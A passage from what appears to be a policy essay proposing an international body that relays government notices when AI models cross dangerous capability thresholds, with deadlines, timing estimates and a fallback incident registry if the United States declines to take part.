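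A recipient should be free to pass protective instructions to its own operators but should need the sender's permission to share anything more, and the sender should have to answer by a deadline. The health rules suggest that the body should also be able to accept a report from a company, a whistleblower or another country's institute and ask the home government to confirm it within a day. If the home government did not answer, the body could tell members that it had asked. This would put some pressure on a government that preferred silence, without giving the body any power over it.

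Suppose a developer had three days to tell its home government that a model had passed the threshold, the government had one day to notify the body, and the body forwarded the notice that evening without instructions. Every member would know by day four, after about 3% of a four-month lead time. ENISA's wait for an invitation to use Mythos took up 44%. Instructions would take longer, because someone would first have to work out which products are exposed.

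If the United States stayed out, other willing countries could still run such a system, but they would share different information. Members would report break-ins on their own networks, which they can detect without anyone's permission. AISI could contribute findings on American models when the developers agreed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could report to the body directly, as the Paris Call's language on early warning seems to invite, until Washington told them to stop. The system would begin as an incident registry much like the one the scientists want, with a few capability warnings when companies chose to send them.
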